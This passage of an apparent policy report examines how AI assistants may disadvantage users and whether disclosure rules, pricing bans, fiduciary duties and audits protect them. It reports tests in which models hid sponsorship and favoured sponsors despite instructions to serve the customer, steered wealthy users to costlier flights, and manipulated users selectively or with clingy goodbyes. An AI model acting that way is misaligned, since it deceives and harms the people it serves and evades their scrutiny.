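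The platform and sellers never communicated or agreed to anything, so Affonso argues that competition law would struggle to deal with the harm. "Collusion" is too strong a word, since each did what paid best. But the result suggests that the platform matters more than the sellers. In a further test, sellers' tactics still helped buyers when payments counted for two-thirds of the ranking, and harmed them only when payments decided it entirely.

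The shopping agent in this simulation was a formula rather than a working language model, and its biases came from tests of older models. Most of the harm came from its preference for products listed near the top. When that preference was removed and only the sellers' descriptions could influence the agent, buyers did better than in the original market. A provider might get some of this benefit by having its assistant compare products in random order.

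Platforms may also be able to charge directly for an agent's attention. *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (2026) models a platform where an agent needs a token to inspect each product, and sellers can buy tokens for the agent. This could help buyers, who would otherwise have to pay for those searches themselves. But the more the platform charges for tokens, the less the agent searches and the less buyers gain.

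## Does telling users about the advantage protect them?

Many of the losses described so far depend on something the user doesn't know, such as who paid for a recommendation or which data went into a price. The obvious remedy is to tell the user, and several recent laws on AI systems require this. An older economic argument implies that such laws should hardly be necessary, because firms will reveal the facts voluntarily.

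### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers with good news will prove it, so buyers should treat silence as bad news. The same unravelling can lead buyers to reveal what they would pay when they are the ones with private information.

Suppose three AI booking assistants save their users $100, $50 and $30 a year. Users know these figures but not which assistant is which, and each provider charges as much as users will pay. Users would pay up to $60, the average, for an assistant they can't identify. If proof costs nothing, the best provider proves its figure and charges $100. Users then know that any provider without proof has one of the other two assistants, and they would pay only $40, the average of those two. The middle provider therefore does better to prove its figure and charge $50. Only the worst provider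 has no reason to prove its figure, so users can infer that an assistant without proof is the one that saves $30.

Users end up knowing exactly what they are buying, but in this example they keep none of the gain. The table shows what happens when one of the assumptions fails.

| Situation | Who proves its quality | Prices (best, middle, worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof is free and everyone notices silence | Best and middle | $100, $50, $30 |
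| Proof costs $30 per user | Best only | $100, $40, $40 |
| Nobody can prove anything | Nobody | $60, $60, $60 |
| Nine users in ten ignore silence | Best only | $100, $60, $60 |

If proof costs $30 per user, the middle provider would keep only $20 after proving its figure, so it would stay silent and users couldn't tell it from the worst provider. If users can't verify claims, all three providers would claim to save them $100, and users would learn nothing from the claims.

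In the last row, nine users in ten assume a silent provider is average. The middle provider can charge them $60, which brings in $54 per potential user, compared with $50 if it proved its figure to everyone. The worst provider does the same, and each of its customers loses $30.

Real buyers do seem to make this mistake. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough when a seller told them nothing, and that sellers exploited this by hiding poor results. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that makers of healthy foods tend to publish nutrition facts voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy foods often don't. When labels become compulsory, people change what they buy.

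AI providers do advertise some good news. Anthropic's promise that Claude has no ads is the kind of statement Grossman and Milgrom would expect, and users could reasonably wonder about a provider that makes no such promise. But users can't easily check such promises. A provider can also publish only the tests on which its model did well, and users won't notice the omission unless they know which tests are missing.

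### What the law requires

A law that requires firms to disclose information also has to specify what they must disclose. These are some of the main rules in the EU and the United States as of December 2026.

| Rule | What users must learn | In force since | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | They are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
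| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | An algorithm used their personal data to set the price | 10 November 2025 | $1,000 per violation |
| US ban on deceptive practices | A promotion is paid for, if they might not realise it | Long-standing (guidance revised in 2023) | Depends on the case |
| New York's AI companion law | They are not talking to a human | 5 November 2025 | $15,000 a day |
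| California's companion chatbot law | The chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person might think otherwise | 1 January 2026 | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the EU law amending the AI Act, in force since 27 July, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems but kept the August date for Article 50. However, providers of existing generative AI systems got until 2 December to meet a related duty to mark AI-generated content, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*.

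The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they strictly interpret the duty to tell users they are dealing with AI. A provider can't hide the notice in its terms and conditions, and calling a chatbot an "assistant" is not enough. The law allows an exception when the use of AI is obvious, but the guidelines limit this to cases with almost no doubt, such as a coding tool available only to professional developers, and generally rule it out for systems open to the public.

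One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough. The guidelines call for reminders where the risks are greater, for example when a system gives financial or health advice or when users may become attached to an AI companion. They also warn that people stop noticing banners they see too often.

Agents that make bookings, buy things or negotiate must also disclose whom they are acting for. This may be more useful to a traveller than the AI notice, because she would probably bargain differently if she knew that the friendly chatbot worked for the hotel. But the rule may not apply if her own agent does the bargaining, because the guidelines exclude exchanges between AI systems whose outputs are not meant to reach a person.

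Article 50(1) does not require a chatbot to reveal its sponsors or how it uses personal data. Other EU laws cover parts of this. For example, since May 2022 online sellers have had to disclose when they personalise a price through automated decision-making. According to the guidelines, a system can comply with Article 50 and still be illegal for other reasons.

### New York's notice about prices

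New York's pricing law requires businesses, with some exceptions, to disclose when an algorithm set a price using the customer's own data. The disclosure must appear clearly alongside the price and read, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data."

The law was due to take effect on 8 July 2025, but the National Retail Federation, a trade association, challenged it in court. Retail Insight Network reports that the federation called the notice compelled speech and objected that it made algorithms sound dangerous, although retailers also use them for loyalty discounts. The judge, Jed Rakoff, replied that the notice helps prevent confusion about how a business set its price. LexBlog reports that he dismissed the case on 8 October. The law took effect on 10 November, according to Kelley Drye's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect*. The state agreed not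 to penalise businesses for the months the law was on hold.

The National Retail Federation then appealed the ruling on New York's algorithmic-pricing law (MLex, *US retail group appeals New York algorithmic-pricing law ruling*, 2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the challenge, lists the appeal as pending (*National Retail Federation v. James*, 2025).

American courts may be more willing to accept notices than bans. On 29 September 2026, a different judge in the same court temporarily blocked part of a New York law restricting landlords' use of rent-setting software. She treated the software's price recommendations as commercial speech, but called the decision close. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, thinks this reasoning could threaten laws against personalised pricing, including the One Fair Price Act, a ban that New York's legislature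 passed in June. The governor has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, according to WAMC's *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026).

### Paid promotion and companion chatbots

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 2015 policy on disguised advertising, an ad is deceptive if people would mistake it for something else. Its Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, call for clear disclosure when someone who recommends a product has a financial connection to the seller that people wouldn't expect. Both documents are the FTC's interpretation of the law, so the agency still has to show that a particular practice is deceptive.

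These principles fit an AI assistant fairly well. If a real booking site's assistant hid sponsorship as often as the models did in the flight-booking tests, the site would probably be breaking the law. The violation would be hard to detect, because a regulator can't tell from one recommendation whether a hidden instruction produced it.

New York requires companion chatbots to give a notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California requires a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors, and the reminder must also suggest taking a break. Lewis (2026) reports in *Here's where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul* that New York has since gone beyond notices by limiting the chatbot features available to children.

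A reminder could help someone who is confused about what they are talking to. But the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had deliberately started relationships with AI companions, so they already knew they were talking to software. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, most of the manipulative goodbyes also worked within a minute or two, long before a three-hour reminder would appear.

### Can people use information about an AI system's quality?

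Disclosure can also cover how good a system is. Erlei and colleagues tested this with 330 people, who each made 30 decisions for small payments. They judged whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems.

Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%. The researchers varied how many of the ten were bad and what people could see:

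- *No disclosure*: only the systems' names.
- *Partial disclosure*: each system's accuracy in earlier tests.
- *Full disclosure*: its test accuracy and the quality of its training data, which together identified every bad system.

Every system with a low accuracy score was bad, but a third of the bad systems had a high score. These had done well in tests but were unreliable in use, just as a real model can do well on a benchmark and then fail at a customer's task.

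The table shows how often people who delegated would get the right answer if they used the available information as well as possible. The researchers assumed that people would get about 55% right on their own.

| Bad systems out of ten | No disclosure | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 68% | 81% | Not tested |
| Six | 45% | 65% | Not tested |
| Nine | 23% | 34% | 90% |

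When six systems were bad, accuracy scores made delegation better than deciding alone. When nine were bad, delegation was worthwhile only with full disclosure, because three of the four systems with high scores were still bad.

Partial disclosure, a simple label showing accuracy scores, had no significant effect on how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems when they did. They got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were, but did not reliably improve when nine were. People who had accuracy scores and faced six bad systems did about as well as people who had no scores and faced three.

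Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the scores less effectively as bad systems became more common. When nine in ten systems were bad, the share of delegated decisions that went to bad systems was, by their estimate, 55 percentage points too high. That comparison is too harsh, because someone who always chose a system with a high score would still have picked a bad one 75% of the time. Poor use of the scores can therefore explain at most 25 of the 55 points, and the rest arose because the scores didn't contain enough information.

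Experience was a poor substitute for disclosure. People without scores found out after every decision whether it was right, yet their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved over the experiment. They overestimated the number when only three systems were bad and underestimated it when six or nine were.

Full disclosure led to about three more correct answers in every ten than no disclosure in the same market. But people delegated only 58% of their decisions, even though they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. They earned 147 coins less than the 810 they could have expected by delegating everything. They may have trusted themselves too much, wanted to stay in control, or suspected a catch.

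The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of choosing a bad system. All the questions had two possible answers, so a system that is right 15% of the time is much worse than a coin toss, and few real products are that bad. The experiment also leaves out how sellers might respond to the labels. The labels were truthful, and nobody could train a system to score well on the test without making it more useful.

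The experiment also fixed prices. In a real market, users who can't judge quality will pay only what an average system is worth. If bad systems are common, that price may be too low to cover the cost of a good one, and the good providers leave. The economist George Akerlof called this a "market for lemons", a lemon being a bad used car. Disclosure could benefit users by keeping good systems on sale, an effect this experiment was not designed to measure.

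### Does an AI label make people harder to persuade?

The notices in Article 50 disclose a simpler fact, that the user is dealing with an AI system. The European Commission says this should help people decide how far to trust it. Studies of persuasion give some reason to doubt that it will.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some people that an AI model wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that shift, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

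Several of the experiments described earlier fit this result. The people who discussed politics with chatbots in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, and those who chose books with a chatbot's help, already knew they were dealing with AI, so they would have learned nothing new from an Article 50 notice. A sponsorship label is more informative, but it made no significant difference in the book experiment.

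An older field experiment had a very different result. *Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. A voice chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as well as the company's skilled staff. When it said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%.

The customers in this experiment learned that they were talking to a machine, and they could then end the call. Someone who opens ChatGPT for advice has already accepted that it is a machine. Customers may also have been more wary of chatbots in 2019 than they are now. The drop in sales doesn't prove that the notice protected anyone, because some customers may have turned down a loan they would have been glad to have simply because a machine offered it.

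### When disclosure makes advice worse

Telling people about a conflict of interest can also change how the adviser behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Each person received a suggested value from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the person's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

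The advisers who benefited from high estimates suggested about $20 on average when their conflict of interest was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. People who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. They made worse estimates and earned less than people who didn't know, while their advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel less guilty about biased advice once they have given a warning. A chatbot presumably has no guilt to relieve, but it could still learn to exaggerate. If a provider trained its model to maximise sales among users who see a sponsorship label, training would reward whatever overcame their suspicion. The book experiment could not test this, because its labelled and unlabelled chatbots were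 given the same instructions to persuade.

Later studies suggest that the effect depends on the situation. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2013) summed up their results in the title *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. When advisers had to disclose the conflict, more of them avoided it and gave better advice. This may be the strongest argument for sponsorship labels on AI assistants. Even if users ignore the labels, a provider that has to disclose payments for recommendations may decide not to take them.

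Disclosure can also pressure the person who receives it. In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), people trusted advice less after learning of the adviser's conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure was weaker when they could decide in private or change their minds later. People may worry less about offending a shopping chatbot than about offending a doctor, but someone attached to an AI companion might feel the same pressure when it recommends a paid upgrade.

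### Information that could change the decision

Most of these notices reveal that some influence exists, but the user often needs a different fact to make a better choice, as in these versions of the hotel example.

| Situation | Notice that influence exists | Fact that could change her decision |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel paid for its position | "Sponsored" | The old room is still available for $130 |
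| The hotel used her data to set the price | "An algorithm used your personal data" | Most guests pay $150 for the same room |
| The hotel's agent is negotiating with her | "You are talking to an AI system" | The agent works for the hotel |

New York's attorney general argues that the state's algorithmic pricing notice lets people investigate whether a price is fair, control how businesses use their data, and avoid paying more than others, according to MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law*. But the notice is the same whether the algorithm raised or lowered the price, so customers have to investigate for themselves.

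In Dubé and Misra's ZipRecruiter study, personalised pricing would have given most businesses a lower price than the best single price. If all of them saw the notice and the suspicious ones left, more of those leaving would be giving up a discount than avoiding an overcharge. A customer who could also see the typical price would know whether hers was higher or lower. A buyer agent might make the notice more useful, since it could respond by checking the price again without her data.

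People do respond to facts that give them a direct reason to choose one seller over another. Examples are the cheaper gift-card offers that the shopping assistant flagged and, in Erlei's earlier study, the objective of an expert's AI system.

This kind of information is harder to require by law. A regulator can write one sentence that fits every personalised price, but a useful comparison depends on what the user wants and what else is available. The party that knows the alternatives often gains from hiding them. If the law let the seller choose the comparison, a hotel could pick an even more expensive room to make its own look cheap. Standard comparisons, such as the median price other customers paid for the same product, would be harder to manipulate but would not help much when products differ.

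Some users could not act on even the best information. A traveller who has missed the last train may learn that earlier guests paid $150 for the only room left in town, but if the hotel now charges $190, she still has to pay it or sleep at the station.

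## Which rules other than disclosure could protect users?

Some rules limit what companies and their AI systems may do, instead of requiring them to tell users about it. A rule against charging the stranded traveller more because she is stranded could save her $40, whereas knowing that earlier guests paid $150 doesn't help her.

The main proposals work in very different ways, so this section applies each one to the same case. Suppose an assistant reads a traveller's email and infers that she is wealthy. She asks for the cheapest flight, and it recommends one for $336 although a similar flight costs $128. (These prices are Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages for wealthy and poor users in *Et Tu, Brute?*.) The airlines charge everyone the same fares, nobody paid for the recommendation, and nobody told the assistant to favour expensive flights.

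### Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI. According to Radel-Cormann's *Prohibited AI practices* (2025), the bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on them two days later.

Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

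1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

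There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique and the changed behaviour.

DLA Piper (2025) reports that, under the guidelines, a system that uses manipulative techniques can count as doing so "purposefully" even if no human intended to deceive anyone. The ban could therefore cover a chatbot that learns to manipulate users during training.

The traveller's case probably meets the first three conditions. Presenting a $336 flight as the cheapest is arguably deceptive, and she would have chosen the $128 one if she had seen it. The case probably fails the fourth condition, because losing $208 is unlikely to count as significant harm to a wealthy person. Article 5 also covers harm to a group, so a regulator could argue that the losses of thousands of travellers add up to significant harm, but it is unclear whether this argument would succeed.

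Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with a similar test for distorted behaviour and significant harm. Freshfields gives the example of insurance pricing that exploits people's economic situation to charge those on low incomes more. The rule doesn't protect our traveller, because being rich is not a vulnerability, but it fits the payday-loan tests much better. An assistant exploits a user's economic situation if it recommends a very expensive loan after detecting that she is in financial trouble, and the harm could be severe.

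Manipulation is hard to distinguish from ordinary selling. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the ban applies only when an AI system's influence goes beyond "lawful persuasion". Even if a court decided that the chatbots in the book experiment had manipulated readers, choosing the wrong $7 book does nobody significant harm. Article 5 therefore seems not to cover most everyday commercial steering, even when the assistant steers the user unfairly.

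### Limits on personalised pricing

American lawmakers have concentrated on prices. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing outright. In August 2026, the FTC published the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*. Where customers expect everyone to pay the same price, the agency would treat personalised pricing as probably illegal unless the seller discloses the practice, the basis for the price and the types of data used. This is much more than New York requires, which is a one-sentence notice.

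The FTC gives several examples of undisclosed pricing that would concern it, including a hotel that charges a traveller more because her data suggest she is going to a funeral and a ride company that charges more to someone with no competitor's app on her phone. Both resemble Locke's example of the captain in distress. However, the FTC takes no position on whether such prices are unfair when the seller fully discloses them.

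The agency also says that it is poorly understood how common personalised pricing is. It began a study in July 2024, starting with companies that supply pricing tools. In January 2025 its staff published early findings that these tools could use a wide range of personal data to influence the prices people see. Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected that the agency was rushing out unfinished work to meet a political deadline. He now chairs the FTC, which in October 2026 sent orders to companies that set prices themselves. James's *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (2026) lists Delta, United, JetBlue, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. Each has 45 days to respond, so the first answers are due around mid-December.

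A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on personalised pricing on 4 August 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate Judiciary Hearing Reveals Bipartisan Support for Federal Action* (2026) reports that four of the five witnesses wanted new restrictions. The fifth, the marketing professor Z. John Zhang, said that personalised pricing can help customers who are sensitive to price. In the ZipRecruiter results, most customers did benefit, but customers as a whole did not. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, already had a framework for a federal law.

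States and cities have acted faster. The table draws mainly on Skadden's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) and Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026).

| Place | What the measure restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Using personal data to charge more for food | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Personalised pricing by retailers and delivery services | Signed, in force from 1 July 2027 |
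| New Jersey | Personalised prices for groceries | Signed on 23 July 2026 |
| New York State | Individual prices based on personal data | Passed in June, still unsigned in mid-November |
| Seattle | Personalised pricing | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Personalised pricing by retailers and other businesses | Passed by the council on 12 November 2026 |
| Colorado | Individual prices and wages based on surveillance data | Vetoed on 2 June 2026 |

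New York State's bill to ban personalized pricing is among the broadest. Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) says it covers purchase history, browsing history, location, income and inferred household size. Businesses could still change prices in response to demand. According to ArentFox Schiff's *One Price Fits All*, the penalty would be up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, or the profits from the violation if higher.

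Discounts are the hardest part of these laws to get right. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, argued that many residents would lose discounts under the bill he vetoed, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026). But exempting discounts creates a loophole. A hotel could list a room at $200 and privately offer $70 off to a traveller who would pay only $130, which has the same result as openly charging travellers different prices. Consumer Reports warns that businesses may think Connecticut's law allows this.

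Maryland's law targets only higher prices, but whether a price is higher depends on the baseline, and ZipRecruiter had several plausible ones. New York City's ban instead exempts transparent discounts, including those for students and veterans. This exemption probably matches what most people find acceptable, but it doesn't guarantee that customers as a whole gain, as the museum example showed.

None of these measures would help the traveller with the $336 flight, even if all of them covered air travel. Grocery Dive quotes Maryland's definition, which covers setting or offering a price specific to one consumer based on her data. The traveller's fares are the same for everyone, and the assistant uses her data only to choose which one she sees.

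A ban on personalised pricing could even encourage steering. Suppose a hotel can no longer charge one guest $130 and another $200 for the same room. It could offer everyone two nearly identical rooms at those prices and pay an assistant to show only the $200 room to people who would pay that much. The guests would pay the same amounts as before the ban.

### Duties of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers also know much more than the people they advise, and the law requires them to put those people's interests first. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries" of their users. Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* summarises the proposal as duties of loyalty, confidentiality and care.

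Such duties could cover both prices and steering, because they concern whose interests the company serves. In the traveller's case, the provider's failure looks more like a breach of the duty of care than of loyalty. A competent travel agent asked for the cheapest flight would have found it, and the provider had no conflict of interest because nobody had paid for the recommendation. If an airline had paid, the provider would clearly have breached its duty of loyalty by putting its own income before the traveller's interests. The assistant didn't break confidentiality, because it told the airline nothing, but a provider that let trackers collect conversation titles might have broken that duty.

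Khan and Pozen make the best-known criticism of the information fiduciary idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). One of their objections is that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit when users lose. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, agrees that supporters of the idea are vague about how a company could meet its duties to both groups.

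A law could settle the conflict between a company's duties to its users and to its shareholders. Directors already have to obey consumer and safety laws that reduce profits, and investment firms with shareholders also owe duties to their clients. If a statute put users first, directors could follow it without breaching their duty to shareholders. Companies would still be under pressure to interpret the duty to users narrowly, and users would often have no way of noticing if they did.

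Khan and Pozen's broader objection is harder to answer. They doubt that loyalty duties can do much about companies with very large market shares whose business depends on surveillance, and they fear that adopting them would make people complacent about stronger regulation. If a provider makes its money by selling influence over users, a duty of loyalty would change little unless it were strict enough to forbid that business.

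Balkin's idea may suit AI assistants better than the social networks it was first meant for. Someone who lets an assistant read her email and asks it for advice relies on it much as she would on a lawyer. Courts judge lawyers and doctors by professional standards developed over a long time, but nobody has settled what a loyal assistant should do when a wealthy user asks only for "a flight". The idea had appeared in draft federal and state laws by 2020, but US federal law still imposes no general duty of this kind on AI providers.

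### Limits on collecting data and limits on using it

A limit on collection would stop the assistant from reading the traveller's financial emails, while a limit on use would let it read them but not choose her flight based on her wealth. EU data protection law includes both limits. Companies should collect no more personal data than they need and should not reuse it for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Connecticut's 2026 legislation also combines them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm*, it bans the sale of precise location data, lets people ask many data brokers at once to delete their records, and bans some uses of data in pricing.

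Collection limits are easier to enforce, and a company can't misuse or leak data it never had. But they also take away the benefits of that data. The same inbox may contain the date of the traveller's conference and her frequent-flyer number, which would help the assistant find the right flight. Even if the assistant can't read her inbox, her job or neighbourhood might reveal that she is wealthy, and other people's data can reveal a good deal about her too.

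Partial limits can backfire, as some did in the ZipRecruiter simulations and in the tests where assistants could open only two emails. Customers can also be worse off when only some competing firms can personalise prices than when all or none can, according to a 2024 paper by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou that the FTC cites. Restricting sales of data could produce that situation, because a large platform would keep what it learns from its own users while smaller sellers lost access to similar information.

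Limits on data use would better address what went wrong in the traveller's case. The FTC's proposed statement includes a modest version, warning that businesses may break the law if they base personalised prices on data without checking that people consented to that use. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* recommends that the agency go further and restrict harmful uses directly.

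Such limits are harder to enforce because an outsider can't easily see why an assistant made a recommendation. Access records would not be enough to show the reason, because a model can look up a user's finances without using them in its recommendation.

The rule would also need exceptions, because someone who asks for a holiday she can afford wants the assistant to consider her finances. A workable rule might let an assistant use financial data only when the user's request requires it. That would prohibit the $336 recommendation, since the assistant doesn't need to know a user's income to find the cheapest flight.

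### Can outsiders check providers' promises?

Providers can also restrict themselves. Anthropic has promised no ads in Claude, OpenAI has promised that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers, and some providers publish rules for how their models should behave. A promise about advertising would not have helped the traveller, because no advertiser influenced her recommendation. A rule requiring the model to follow the user's stated criteria would help if the model obeyed it, but some models in the flight-booking tests favoured sponsors despite an instruction to act in the customer's interest.

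These promises are voluntary, but they can have legal force in the United States. Under the FTC's general test, a company deceives consumers if it makes a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable people and affect their decisions. A provider that took money to change answers after promising not to would probably meet this definition. It could reduce its legal risk by making a vaguer promise or no promise at all.

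Some promises are much easier to check than others.

| Promise | How outsiders could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No ads in chats | Look for ads in conversations | Sponsored results from outside tools |
| Ads don't change answers | Compare plans with and without ads | Tuning that affects both plans |
| Advertisers don't see conversations | Record what the website sends to trackers | Data that leaves from the provider's own servers |
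| Wealth doesn't affect recommendations | Send the same request from rich and poor test accounts | Steering that affects only a few users |

The last check can require few requests. Suppose the recommended fares vary from one request to the next with a standard deviation of $150. If the assistant recommends flights that cost $208 more to wealthy users than to others, an auditor needs only about ten requests from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. A traveller who sees only one recommendation can't detect it.

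But if the assistant steers only one wealthy user in 50, the average gap falls to about $4, and the auditor needs about 20,000 requests from each group. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, training on user approval produced this kind of selective behaviour. Auditors would do better to create test accounts that resemble the people most at risk, but they would have to guess who those people are.

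Tests by outsiders also reveal price differences without explaining them. James describes a test in which volunteers shopped for identical baskets on Instacart at the same time. The researchers analysed results from 193 volunteers and found about three-quarters of the items at more than one price, sometimes 23% apart. Instacart replied that it had assigned prices at random and did not use personal data, and the test could not disprove this.

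Someone needs to look inside the company to settle such questions. Whistleblowers sometimes make this possible. The New York City Council cited one who said that a ride company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. An agent might also be able to prove which data it used, as in Xie's model, but only if the provider builds the system to allow it. The FTC can demand internal records, and its October orders cover the data, tools and procedures behind each company's prices. An equivalent order to an AI provider could cover the model's hidden instructions, its training objectives and any contracts with sponsors, but the FTC did not send the October orders to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.
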